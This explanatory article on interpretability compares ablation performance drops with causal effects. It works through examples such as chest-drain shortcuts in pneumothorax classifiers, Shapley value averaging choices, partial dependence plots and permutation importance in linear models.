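# Does the performance drop from ablating an input region track its causal importance?

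## What do a performance drop and a causal effect each measure?

A trained machine-learning model takes an input, such as an X-ray, a stretch of heart signal or a row of a spreadsheet, and returns a number. People who act on that number often want to know which parts of the input it came from. A common way to find out is to remove a part, run the model again and measure how much worse it performs. Researchers call the removal an ablation and the loss a performance drop, and many interpret a large drop as a sign that the part was causally important. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) explicitly draws that inference for the units inside a neural network. McGrath and colleagues write in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that worse performance after ablation "seems like a reasonable definition of importance".

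To statisticians, a causal effect is the change in one variable when someone sets another to a different value and leaves everything else alone. For a model, it is the change in the output when someone changes part of the input. This differs from a performance drop, but the two are easy to confuse because both are measured by changing an input and observing the output.

In the nineteenth century, the French physiologist Pierre Flourens ablated animals' nervous systems, removing parts to see which abilities the animals lost. Neuroscientists still reason this way. According to Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) in *Causal Abstraction*, they assume that a brain region helps to produce a behaviour if damage to the region impairs that behaviour. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) add that a single lesion that impairs one function and spares another is not always conclusive, because both functions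 may rely on the same underlying process. Neuroscientists therefore prefer to find a second region where damage has the opposite pattern of effects.

### A model, a region and a score

For example, a model might look for pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) in chest X-rays. Its input x is an X-ray, represented as a list of pixel values. Its output f(x) is a score between 0 and 1, which is higher when the model rates pneumothorax as more likely. After training, f is a fixed function, so the same X-ray always gets the same score. A region R is any part of the input we want to study. Here, R could be the pixels of the left lung. In a table it could be a group of columns, and in a brain recording it could be the channels over one area.

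Most models cannot accept an input with a missing region, so ablating a region usually means overwriting it. The replacement, called the fill, may be black pixels, an average, random noise or the same region from another patient's image, and the choice of fill can change the result.

To say how well the model does, one needs a performance score P that compares its outputs with the true diagnoses over a set of test cases. Accuracy is the simplest: choose a cut-off, say 0.5, call everything above it pneumothorax, and count the share of cases that come out right. AUC does without the cut-off. It is the chance that the model scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ordering. Then:

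**performance drop(R) = P(f on the original inputs) − P(f on the same inputs with R overwritten)**

If blacking out the left lung lowers a model's AUC from 0.90 to 0.82, the performance drop for that region is 0.08. The drop is negative when the model does better without the region. Computing it requires a fixed model, a particular fill for the ablated region, and a set of cases with their true labels. According to *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), most interpretability studies use a similar drop to measure the importance of a model's internal components.

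### Observing a value and setting it

A low barometer reading predicts rain, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't cause rain. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the do-operator to express this difference. P(rain | needle low) is the probability of rain on days when the needle happens to be low, while P(rain | do(needle low)) is the probability of rain when someone forces it low. Forcing a value in this way is called an intervention. It disconnects the needle from the air pressure that normally moves it and leaves the weather unchanged.

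The same gap can appear in tabular data. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a simple example. Two columns, x₁ and x₂, each hold 0 or 1 with equal probability, and they always match. The model, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, returns the first column and ignores the second. The average output is 1 among rows where x₂ is 1 and 0 among rows where x₂ is 0, so x₂ appears to determine the output. But if x₂ is set to 1 in every row and x₁ is left alone, the average output is ½, and it is also ½ if x₂ is set to 0. Setting x₂ has no effect because the model ignores it.

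The model effect of a region is the quantity that comes from setting:

**model effect(R; a, b) = f(x with R set to a) − f(x with R set to b)**

Researchers can report a causal effect for a single input or average it over many, and its definition doesn't involve the true label. Causal effects are also far easier to measure in a model than in the weather, since anyone with a copy of the model can set any input to any value and run it again. Geiger and colleagues make the same point about the inner parts of a network, which researchers can measure and manipulate more precisely than anyone can with brains or economies.

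### Three meanings of "causal importance"

The question of whether a region of an X-ray is causally important for pneumothorax could mean at least three things. Chest drains are a good example for distinguishing them.

A chest drain is a flexible tube that a doctor inserts through the chest wall to let the trapped air out, and it can be very conspicuous on an X-ray. Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020), in *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, report that more than 70% of the pneumothorax cases in one dataset had one. A model can therefore score well by finding the tube, but this is little use because doctors already know that a patient with a tube has a problem. *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* evaluated models trained on public data on 3,062 X-rays and found them so biased towards tubes that, in some subgroups, they could not distinguish patients with a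 pneumothorax from those without.

Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) partly measured classifiers' reliance on drains in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*. They built training sets in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain, and trained a classifier on each. Then they used an image generator to add drains to, or remove them from, a set of test X-rays in which drains were equally common among healthy and sick patients.

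The model effect is how much the drain changes the model's output. For the classifier with the most lopsided training, painting a drain into an X-ray raised the predicted confidence in pneumothorax by 0.22 on average, while painting one out lowered it by 0.04. For the classifier with balanced training, neither edit changed the average by more than 0.02. The effect therefore depends on the model and on whether the X-ray had a drain to begin with.

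The world effect is the drain's effect on the patient, and here it has the opposite sign to the drain's effect on the classifier. A drain lets air out, so inserting one should make the pneumothorax shrink, and removing one does not cure it. No experiment on the classifier could reveal this. To keep the two effects apart, Janzing and colleagues use separate symbols for an object's true feature and the number given to the algorithm. Intervening on the number shows how the algorithm responds, but not what causes what outside the computer.

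The third quantity is how much performance a new model would lose if it were trained without ever seeing the drain. It depends on the data and the learning method, not on any particular trained model. The same experiment gives a rough estimate. The classifier trained on images where the drain was tied to the disease reached an AUC of 0.98 on test images with the same tie. The classifier trained on images where the drain carried no information reached 0.70 on test images of that kind. This suggests that the drain adds about 0.28 of AUC in a hospital where every pneumothorax patient has one, and nothing where drains are equally common in patients with and without pneumothorax. The estimate is rough because the two classifiers differed in their test images as well as their training, and nobody removed the drains and retrained a model.

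A newly trained model can need a region much less than a doctor does. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, covered the lungs in a large collection of chest X-rays and trained networks on what was left. For effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lung, these networks still reached AUCs of at least 0.85, even with a whole rectangle around the lungs blacked out. A radiology resident who looked at images without lungs found only 2 of the 35 conditions present. Some of the information came from outside the lungs, since birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam were enough for an AUC of 0.72. On complete X-rays from another collection, the networks trained without lungs reached an AUC of only 0.63 at best, though those trained on whole images also did poorly there, with 0.72 for effusion.

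A model also doesn't always use the information it has encoded. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained a network on data in which 75% of pneumothorax cases had a drain. Its AUC was 0.995 on test images where drain and disease went together, but 0.23 on images where they conflicted. In the second group, the network scored a healthy patient with a drain above a sick patient without one about three times in four. They then rescaled the scores separately for patients with and without drains, without changing the network, and both AUCs came to 0.73. The test set had only 100 images, but the gap is too large to be explained by the small sample. The network had learned signs of the disease itself, but the drain had more influence on its scores.

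### Ablation as an intervention

The performance drop and the model effect are both causal measures. Geiger and colleagues define a hard intervention as setting a variable to a constant in place of the rule that normally determines its value. Blacking out a lung is a hard intervention on the lung's pixels, written do(R = black).

Comparing a model's AUC on patients with and without drains is observational, because nobody sets whether a drain is present. In a comparison of this sort by Graf and colleagues, three earlier models had AUCs between 5.3% and 8.8% lower on images without tubes than on all images together, while one of their own networks scored 0.941 on both. This suggests that the earlier models relied on tubes, but patients without drains may differ in other ways, such as having a smaller pneumothorax. Weng and colleagues warn that if pacemakers and text markers tend to appear on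 the same X-rays, AUC alone cannot show which of them a model relies on. Painting out the pacemaker and leaving the text can separate their effects.

Since ablation is an intervention, what remains to ask is which intervention it performs, and how much of the result survives in the score.

The meaning of "removing the lung" depends on what replaces it. A model effect compares two stated values, such as drain and no drain, whereas an ablation compares the original region with a fill that may be unlike anything in the model's training data. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* distinguishes two kinds of damage that ablation can cause: deletion, in which the model loses the information that was there, and spoofing, in which the replacement causes the model to treat the input as a different one. The performance drop measures the combined effect of both.

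In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) sorted 26 methods by how they remove a feature, which model behaviour they examine and how they summarise the result. One method blanks out patches of an image and tracks the prediction. Another shuffles a column of a table and tracks the error over the whole dataset, and a third trains a separate model without the column. All three remove one thing at a time, but there is no general reason to expect them to produce the same ranking.

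Whether a performance drop reflects a change in the model's output depends on the metric. Suppose that blacking out the lung lowers a sick patient's score from 0.9 to 0.6. With a cut-off of 0.5, the patient is still classified as sick, so accuracy doesn't change. If every other patient's score also falls by 0.3, AUC doesn't change either, because the patients' ranking stays the same, even though the model effect is 0.3 for everyone.

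Weng and colleagues flipped every drain in the balanced test set, painting out existing drains and adding one to each image that had none. The predictions of the most biased classifier, which relied on drains the most, shifted by 0.13 on average, but its AUC stayed at 0.65. In a balanced set, flipping the drains can help about as many cases as it hurts, so the performance drop alone would have made the drain look irrelevant to this classifier.

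Some researchers avoid this by measuring the change in output directly. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) defines input ablation as the distance between a language model's outputs with and without the removed words, regardless of whether either output is correct. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) calls a piece of a network causally unimportant to the extent that one can ablate it without changing the output. Both that paper and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) require the output to stay the same whichever combination of unimportant pieces one ablates, which is a stricter test than ablating all of them together. A piece could count as important by this standard even if ablating it did not reduce accuracy.

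Performance also depends on what counts as the right answer after the edit. In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) removed the pneumothorax from X-rays but left the drain in place, so the correct diagnosis became "no pneumothorax". A classifier trained on data where drains almost always meant disease had an accuracy of 93.3% on ordinary test images and 17.9% on the edited ones. A more robust classifier, which had also learned to outline the pneumothorax and the drain, went from 93.7% to 81.7%. In an ordinary ablation study the labels stay the same, and a large drop suggests that the model was using the removed region. Here the labels changed with the image, so the first classifier's 75-point drop suggests that it relied little on the pneumothorax. It still returned "pneumothorax" for about four in five of the edited images.

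## How is the causal effect of an input region estimated from a trained model?

Two runs of the model give the exact model effect for a single input. Researchers need to estimate the effect when they want an average over many inputs, or when the thing they want to change, such as a chest drain, has no single number that they can overwrite.

### Setting a region and averaging over the rest

Suppose a bank's model scores loan applicants from their income and age. The bank wants to know how an income of 50,000 instead of 30,000 changes the score. The basic recipe is:

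1. Take a set of real applicants.
2. Overwrite every income with 50,000, leave each age as it is, and average the model's scores.
3. Repeat step 2 with 30,000.
4. Subtract the average at 30,000 from the average at 50,000.

In symbols, the average for a value a over n applicants is

**E[f(a, X_rest)] ≈ (1/n) × the sum over i of f(a, x_rest,i)**

Here x_rest,i is everything in applicant i's input except the income. The rest of the input varies as it does across all applicants, whatever they earn, which is called marginal averaging. Conditional averaging instead uses only the applicants who actually earn 50,000. They may well be older than the applicants who earn 30,000, and the difference between the averages for the two groups would then mix the effect of income with the effect of age.

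Income and age are related in life, so it may seem odd to change one and leave the other alone. Janzing and colleagues justify it with their separation of an object's true features from the numbers given to the model. An intervention changes only the number entered for income. Nobody's age responds to a number on a form, so the other inputs keep their usual joint distribution, including any relations among themselves. It follows that

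**E[output | do(R = a)] = E[f(a, X_rest)]**

so the marginal average is an interventional quantity. The derivation uses only one piece of causal knowledge, that a model's inputs cause its output, and this is true by construction. It doesn't matter whether age affects income in the world.

*Causal Perspectives on “Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models”* (Zhao, 2024) reaches the same conclusion from the usual assumptions of causal inference. The most important assumption is that the variable being changed and the outcome have no hidden common cause. This is rarely guaranteed in observational studies of people, but it holds automatically when the outcome is the model's own output.

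### A feature that the model ignores

The two-column example from the previous section, in which x₁ and x₂ always match and the model returns x₁, shows how much the result depends on the choice of average. Janzing and colleagues use this example to compute Shapley values, which assign each input feature a share of the difference between one output and the average output. The calculation reveals the features one at a time, records the change in the expected output at each step, and averages each feature's contribution over all possible orders.

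Take a row in which both columns are 1. The model returns 1 and its average output is ½, so there is ½ to divide. The expected outputs are:

| Features revealed | Conditional averaging | Marginal averaging |
|---|---|---|
| None | ½ | ½ |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 1 | ½ |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The table's columns differ only where only x₂ is known, because conditional averaging treats x₂ = 1 as an observation, while marginal averaging sets x₂ to 1.

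Under conditional averaging, revealing x₂ first raises the expected output from ½ to 1, while revealing it after x₁ doesn't change it. The Shapley value of x₂ is the average of these two contributions, ½ and 0, so x₂ gets ¼ even though the model ignores it, and x₁ gets the other ¼. Under marginal averaging, x₂ contributes 0 in both orders, so x₁ gets the whole ½.

The same problem arises when columns are only partly correlated. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) analyses a linear model with two standardised features whose correlation is ρ. If the model ignores x₁ and multiplies x₂ by β, conditional averaging still gives x₁ a Shapley value of ½ρβx₁, so the undeserved credit grows in proportion to the correlation.

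Janzing and colleagues also tested linear models numerically, including some that they fitted to smartphone recordings of human activity. Marginal averaging came closer to the correct attributions. This is weaker evidence than the two-column example, because they defined the correct attribution as a feature's coefficient times its distance from its mean, which is exactly what marginal averaging computes for a linear model, apart from sampling error.

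### Inputs that could not exist

The objection to marginal averaging is that it runs the model on impossible inputs. In the two-column example, it pairs x₂ = 1 with x₁ = 0, a combination that never occurs. In Rozenfeld's example, a model's inputs include a person's age and whether they have a driving licence, and marginal averaging gives licences to children under 16. The model returns a number for these children, but no training example constrained that number.

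According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Aas, Jullum and Løland object to marginal averaging in risk management, where it can produce implausibly large attributions for highly correlated features. *InstaSHAP* (2025) makes the related criticism that marginal methods overemphasise the model's algebra at the expense of the data's statistical structure.

If one model returns x₁, another returns x₂, and the two columns always match in real data, the models agree on every real row. Marginal averaging still gives all the credit to x₁ in the first model and to x₂ in the second. This information is what an engineer needs when worried that one of the columns might fail, but it is of little use to a scientist who wants to know which measurement is informative.

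Rozenfeld replies that extrapolation is a practical problem, caused by sparse data or by models that extrapolate badly, and that researchers can often reduce it. Conditional averaging is flawed in principle because it treats correlation as causation. For two features, Rozenfeld shows that the conditional Shapley values are the average of those that would be correct if x₁ caused x₂ and those that would be correct if x₂ caused x₁.

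*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) argues that conditional and marginal averaging estimate different quantities, and that neither is better for every purpose. Conditional averaging is better for finding which features carry information about the prediction in real data, because the extrapolation in marginal averaging is a drawback there. Marginal averaging is becoming the more common choice in practice, and Gnasso notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for Shapley values, use it by default.

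I think the marginal side has the better case when the target is the model effect, since an estimator that finds an effect where the model has none is estimating something else. But extrapolation can be a large problem even if it is only a practical one. If most of the altered inputs are impossible, the average mostly describes behaviour that will never matter. The same choice between marginal and conditional values arises in deciding how to fill an ablated region.

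### Partial dependence

A partial dependence plot repeats the basic recipe for a range of values and draws the averages as a curve. Zhao and Hastie (2019) noticed in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* that its formula is identical to Pearl's back-door adjustment, a standard way to estimate real-world effects from observational data. Back-door adjustment compares outcomes at different values of a variable among otherwise similar cases, then averages the comparisons over the whole population. If the model has learned the expected outcome accurately, the two calculations give the same number. That number can be interpreted as an effect on the model's output without further assumptions, but interpreting it as a real-world effect requires assumptions about what causes what.

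Zhao and Hastie drew partial dependence plots of house prices against air pollution for 506 areas around Boston, using three kinds of model. Predicted prices barely changed with pollution up to a fairly high level, then fell. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the fall is causal or comes from something missing from the dataset. For a dataset of cars, the direction of the effect of slower acceleration on predicted fuel economy differed between the three models, although the effect was small in all of them. Each curve describes only the model used to draw it, and another model trained on the same data can show a different effect.

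The average can also hide effects that cancel out. If raising a feature adds 0.2 to half the outputs and subtracts 0.2 from the rest, the partial dependence curve is flat. An individual conditional expectation plot avoids this by drawing one curve for each case. In the Boston data, nearly all the individual curves fell at the same pollution level. In the car data, some curves rose over a range of accelerations where others fell.

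Accumulated local effects reduce the extrapolation by changing a feature only slightly from its actual value, rather than setting it to the same value in every case. For each part of the feature's range, the method takes the cases with values near there, nudges the feature, and averages the change in output. It then adds up these averages across the range to produce a curve. For example, it might change a 40-year-old's age to 41, but it would never change it to 12. Zhao shows that this curve also has a causal interpretation, provided that no hidden common cause links the feature to the other inputs it influences.

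### Adding and removing a concept

None of these methods works directly for a drain in an X-ray, because a drain can lie anywhere in the image and no fixed set of pixels represents it. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, criticise earlier causal methods for explaining outputs in terms of pixels, when larger features that people can interpret would be more useful. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) point out in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* that confounding isn't an issue for pixels, because the pixels of a given image fully determine the output. But concepts such as cars and bicycles tend to appear together, so it is easy to mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other.

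Goyal and colleagues define the causal concept effect as

**E[f(image) | do(concept present)] − E[f(image) | do(concept absent)]**

The definition assumes that someone can change one concept without changing any others, which is impossible if, for instance, two concepts exclude each other. The effect also depends on how the concept gets into the image. Pasting the same car into every street scene is a different intervention from having a car drive down the street.

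To test estimators against a known answer, Goyal and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish horizontal from vertical bars. They made colour a misleading clue by varying how many bars of each kind were red. Because they had drawn the bars, they could recolour each one without changing anything else and measure the true effect of colour.

They then estimated the same effect with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. They also gave the network the bar's colour and orientation, so that they could change the colour separately. One estimator draws a random code, generates a red and a green image from it, and compares the classifier's outputs on the two. Another encodes a real image, generates a version in the other colour, and compares the classifier's outputs on the original and the new version. As a baseline,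 they compared the classifier's average outputs for red and green bars without editing any images.

| Red bars among horizontal / vertical | True effect | Two generated images | Real image and generated edit | No editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 |

The comparison without editing overestimates the effect in every row, and gives a nonzero effect even for the classifier that ignored colour. Comparing two generated images gives an estimate close to the true effect. Comparing a real image with a generated one can miss most of the effect, perhaps because only one of the two images then has the generator's flaws. But on coloured digits, both of these methods came within about 0.005 of the true effect.

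A generator learns from data in which concepts occur together, so it can pick up the confounding it is supposed to remove. When used to add a bicycle, for example, it may also add a car, and the estimate will then include the car's effect. Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks. Changing the class itself, such as turning a 3 into a 7, should have a large effect, and changing a meaningless random label should have almost none. On the coloured digits, the first effect was 0.152, out of a maximum of about 0.2, and the second was 0.003. They warn that an estimate can pass both checks and still be wrong, but that failing them suggests it is badly wrong.

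The true effect was unknown for photographs of faces. The estimates for blonde hair mostly agreed with those from another image generator, which is some reassurance, though both generators could make the same mistake.

### Changing a property gradually

Comparing only "present" and "absent" can miss effects at intermediate values. Penzel and Denzler (2026), in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, give the example of a model that estimates a person's age. The estimate may rise as hair goes from brown to grey, then fall as it goes on to white, because some young people dye their hair platinum blonde. A comparison of brown with white could therefore find no effect.

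One method uses an image editor that follows written instructions and has a setting for how strongly it applies them. The method raises this setting in equal steps to produce a series of images, runs the classifier on each, and averages the absolute change in output per step. A score of 0.01 means the output moves by about one percentage point per step. Random fluctuations in the output can also produce a high score, so the method includes a test that shuffles the series 10,000 times and checks that the real order scores higher than the shuffled ones.

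In one test, three networks were trained to distinguish cats from dogs. One was trained on ordinary photographs and two on biased sets, the first with only dark cats and light dogs and the second with only light cats and dark dogs. When the fur of a light-coloured dog was darkened, both biased networks changed their answers, and the network with ordinary training didn't. Yet the scores for this image were close, at 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased networks and 0.0099 for the other. Averaged over all the dark cats in the test set, the gap was clearer, at 0.0047 and 0.0031 against 0.0015. The score measures how much an output moves, so plotting the outputs as well helps show where they end up.

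The score also doesn't show whether the editor changed something besides the fur. Penzel and Denzler recommend looking at the edited images, and they report cases where the edit failed. A person looking at the images will notice if a dog has turned into a cat, but not a subtle change in texture that only the network is sensitive to.

Some of their experiments don't use generators. For skin cancer classifiers, they gradually blended coloured patches into photographs of melanomas. In all four network designs, networks that had learned to associate such patches with harmless moles scored at least eight times higher than networks that had never seen them. They also photographed toy animals on a turntable and gave the pictures to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The match with the correct name was strongest when the animal stood sideways and weakest when it faced towards or away from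 the camera. Because they rotated the animals physically, no image editor could bias the intervention, but few medical datasets allow anything similar.

### Effects that pass through other features

The edits above aim to change one feature and keep the rest of the input fixed, so they estimate direct effects. A total effect also includes the effects of any changes the feature causes in other features. For example, painting a drain into an X-ray shows the drain's direct effect on a classifier. Inserting a real drain into the patient would also let trapped air out, so the next X-ray would show both the drain and a better-inflated lung. The drain might raise the classifier's score while the better-inflated lung lowered it, and the total effect is the net change in the score.

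Let X be the feature that changes from x* to x, and Z the other inputs that it influences. In Pearl's definitions, as *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) presents them, the effects are:

- **Total effect:** X changes and Z responds.
- **Controlled direct effect:** X changes while someone holds Z at a chosen value.
- **Natural direct effect:** X changes while Z keeps the value it had under x*.
- **Natural indirect effect:** X stays at x* while Z takes the value it would have had under x.

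Direct and total effects can have opposite signs. *Causal Dependence Plots* (Loftus, Bynum and Hansen, 2023) gives a hypothetical example in which parental income P determines school funding F, and both affect graduates' starting salary S. Leaving out random noise, F = 2P³ and S = F − P². Suppose a model has learned the salary equation perfectly and P rises from 0 to 1. With funding held fixed, the predicted salary falls by 1, which is the direct effect. The total effect is a rise of 1, because funding also increases and adds 2 to the predicted salary.

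Loftus and colleagues prove that partial dependence plots show natural direct effects, so a plot for this model would show only the fall. To find the total effect, they use a causal model of the inputs to work out how funding would change, then run the predictor on the resulting inputs. The causal model doesn't have to describe the outcome.

Zhao and Hastie found a similar reversal in the Boston data. House prices rise with distance from the city's main employment centres. But when they held an area's other attributes fixed, their model predicted lower prices further out, mainly among areas close to the centres. They suggest that people will pay to live near the centres but dislike the crime and other problems there. To treat the overall rise as a total effect, they had to assume that no other variable in the dataset determines an area's distance from the centres.

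Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) object in *Causal Shapley Values* that Janzing and colleagues' separation leaves out indirect effects. In their example, a model predicts bicycle rentals from temperature and ignores the season. On two days at 13 °C, one in autumn and one in winter, marginal Shapley values give the same explanation, even though 13 °C is cool for autumn and warm for winter. Causal Shapley values apply the intervention to the real feature, so setting the season also shifts the expected temperature. The season then gets some credit for its effect on temperature.

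Causal Shapley values require a causal graph, a diagram of which features cause which, and the data alone may not determine it. In Janzing and colleagues' two-column example, if x₂ causes x₁ in the world, then setting the real x₂ to 1 makes x₁ equal 1, and the causal Shapley value of x₂ is ¼, the same as under conditional averaging. If x₁ causes x₂, or if something else causes both, the value is 0. The data and the model are the same in all three cases, so an error in the graph alone can change the value.

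Causal Shapley values also become very slow to compute as the number of features grows. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) adapts a faster method, integrated gradients, which moves from a baseline input to the real input in small steps. At each step, the ordinary method multiplies each feature's movement by the slope of the output with respect to that feature, and it adds up the results. The causal version first trains a simple model to predict each feature from its causes. It then splits each feature's movement into a part that its causes explain, which is credited to those causes, and a remainder, which counts as the feature's direct effect.

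In simulations with known causes, the method ranked the features at the top of the causal graph almost exactly in order of their true total effects, and causal Shapley values did nearly as well. Conditions were favourable because Michiels and colleagues gave both methods the true causal equations. The results got worse when they removed or reversed arrows in the graph, but adding arrows did little harm. A hidden common cause also distorts the results, because the method counts its influence as part of a feature's direct effect.

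Michiels and colleagues also applied the method to a network that detects whether cells have been exposed to interferon-β, an immune signal. The method was better than standard methods at picking out the genes that control the response, but worse at picking out those whose activity changed most. They say the method isn't meant for debugging a model. A gene can rank highly because it controls other genes, even if the model doesn't use the gene itself.

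## When do the performance drop and the causal effect agree?

The performance drop and the causal effect agree most closely in a linear model with squared loss. A linear model multiplies each input feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. Squared loss is the average squared difference between the model's outputs and the true outcomes, so a performance drop means a rise in the loss.

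### The case where they match

Suppose a linear model predicts patients' blood pressure, and one of its features, x, has the coefficient b. For each patient, let e be the true blood pressure minus the prediction. Mean fill replaces x with its average over all patients, x̄. This changes the prediction by b(x̄ − x), so the error becomes e + b(x − x̄). Squaring the new error and averaging over the patients gives

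**new loss = average of e² + 2b × average of e(x − x̄) + b² × average of (x − x̄)²**

The first term is the old loss. The middle term is zero if least squares chose the coefficients, which means that they minimise the squared loss on these patients. If the errors still rose or fell with x, a different b would have reduced the loss further. The last term is b² times the variance of x, so

**rise in loss under mean fill = b² × Var(x)**

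Permutation shuffles the column, so that each patient gets the value of a randomly chosen patient. The original value and its replacement now both vary around the mean, and the average squared gap between two randomly chosen values is twice the variance:

**rise in loss under permutation = 2b² × Var(x)**

Hooker and Mentch (*Please Stop Permuting Features*, 2019) prove the permutation result, which holds no matter how strongly the features are correlated. Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (*Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*, 2025) also derive it and note that dropping the feature instead of permuting it changes the value only by a factor of 2.

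The model effect is simpler. Raising x by one standard deviation changes the output by b times that deviation. The square of this is b² × Var(x), the same as the rise in loss under mean fill. Both measures therefore put features in the same order of size, as in this made-up example:

| Feature | Coefficient | Standard deviation | Effect of one standard deviation | Loss rise, mean fill | Loss rise, permutation |
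|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 18 |
| B | −2 | 1 | −2 | 4 | 8 |
| C | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The loss squares the effects, so it exaggerates the differences between them. A's effect is three times C's, but A's drop is nine times as large. Bladen and colleagues take the square root of the drop to undo this.

Hooker and Mentch tested how far the agreement extends beyond linear models. They simulated an outcome that depended linearly on ten features, with coefficients from 0 to 1.5, and trained linear models, random forests (which average many decision trees) and small neural networks on 2,000 cases at a time. When the features were independent, permutation ranked them in the order of their true coefficients for all three kinds of model. When two of the features were strongly correlated, only the linear models kept the correct order. The forests and networks had to extrapolate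 to combinations of values that were not in their training data.

### What the match depends on

Besides coefficients that fit the data, the match depends on four conditions:

- The model is additive, meaning that a feature's effect on the output doesn't depend on the other features.
- The model responds sensibly to the fill.
- The drop and the effect refer to changes of comparable size.
- The metric registers every change in the output.

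An additive model can be nonlinear, passing each feature through a curve of any shape before adding up the results. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, point out that permuting a feature then amounts to permuting the values of its curve. The variance of those values replaces b² × Var(x). *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) uses this variance itself as an importance measure. For a linear model whose features have a variance of 1, this measure equals b², half the permutation drop.

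When an input's contribution is curved, the model effect depends on which two values are compared. Suppose x is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and contributes x² to the output. Changing x from −1 to 1 has no effect, but permuting it raises the squared loss by 4/9 if the model is correct. This increase is twice the variance of x², 2/9, which depends on all three values of x rather than only −1 and 1.

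Small changes can mislead in a similar way. Some methods measure the slope of the output at each real case. Hooker and Mentch note that if the output jumps at a threshold far from any real case, these slopes will all be low, even though the feature can change the output a lot.

The drop also depends on how much the feature varies among the test cases. Feature C has by far the largest effect per unit but the smallest drop, because it barely varies. Fisher and colleagues observe that if every patient receives a treatment, scrambling the treatment column changes nothing, so the drop is zero. Changing a patient's entry to "untreated" could still have a large effect on the model's output.

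### Changes that the metric misses

As in the earlier example of the blacked-out lung, accuracy and AUC can miss changes in the output. Suppose a model gives two sick patients scores of 0.9 and 0.7, and two healthy patients scores of 0.5 and 0.4. Ablating a region lowers every score by 0.3, so the sick patients now have 0.6 and 0.4 and the healthy ones 0.2 and 0.1. The model effect of the ablation is −0.3 for every patient, but the performance drop depends on the metric:

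| Metric | Before | After | Performance drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Accuracy, cut-off 0.55 | 100% | 75% | 25 points |
| Accuracy, cut-off 0.45 | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| Accuracy, cut-off 0.3 | 50% | 100% | −50 points |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.1275 | 0.1425 | 0.015 |

AUC stays at 1 because both sick patients still score above both healthy ones. More generally, AUC stays the same under any transformation of the scores that preserves their order (*Performance metrics in machine learning*, 2026).

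With the cut-off at 0.55, the ablation pushes one sick patient's score below it, so the model misclassifies that patient. At 0.45, the ablation causes the same error but corrects the misclassification of one healthy patient, so the number of errors stays the same. At 0.3, the original model classified both healthy patients as sick, and the ablation corrects both errors. The same ablation can therefore make the region look useful, irrelevant or harmful, depending on the cut-off.

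The Brier score is squared loss applied to probabilities, so any change in a patient's score affects it. But it hardly changes here, because the ablation makes the scores much worse for the sick patients and much better for the healthy ones, and these effects nearly cancel out. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) includes a proof that an order-preserving change in the scores can raise the Brier score, lower it or leave it unchanged.

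AUC can also detect effects that accuracy misses. If only 5% of cases are positive, a random forest may classify every case as negative and have an error rate of 5%. Permuting a feature may then change the forest's probabilities without changing any classification. Janitza, Strobl and Boulesteix (2013), in *An AUC-based permutation variable importance measure for random forests*, simulated data with 15 features related to the outcome and 50 noise features, and reduced the share of the smaller class from 50% to as little as 1%. With balanced classes, the drops in accuracy and in AUC were about equally good at separating the related features from the noise. As the imbalance grew, the drop in accuracy stopped separating them, and the drop in AUC did better.

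*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) recommends using the log-probability of the correct answer for language models, which can still show a change when accuracy is at 0% or close to 100%.

### Sign and labels

In the table of linear features, A raises the output and B lowers it, but both have positive drops because squaring removes the sign of the effect. The sign of a performance drop shows whether the region helped the model predict correctly, not whether it raised or lowered the output. A region that correctly lowers the scores of healthy patients has a positive drop, and so does one that correctly raises the scores of sick patients.

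Fisher and colleagues describe the permutation drop as the causal effect of an intervention on the model's performance. Performance depends on the true labels as well as the outputs, and a formula from Hooker and Mentch's proof separates the two. Let d be a case's original output minus its output after the ablation, and e its original error. Then

**rise in squared loss = average of d² + 2 × average of (e × d)**

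The first term is the average squared effect of the ablation on the model's output, which doesn't involve the labels. The second term depends on the labels through the model's errors. It is zero for a linear model fit by least squares and evaluated on its training data. It is also zero for any model whose output for every possible input equals the average outcome given that input, provided that the fill carries no extra information about the outcome.

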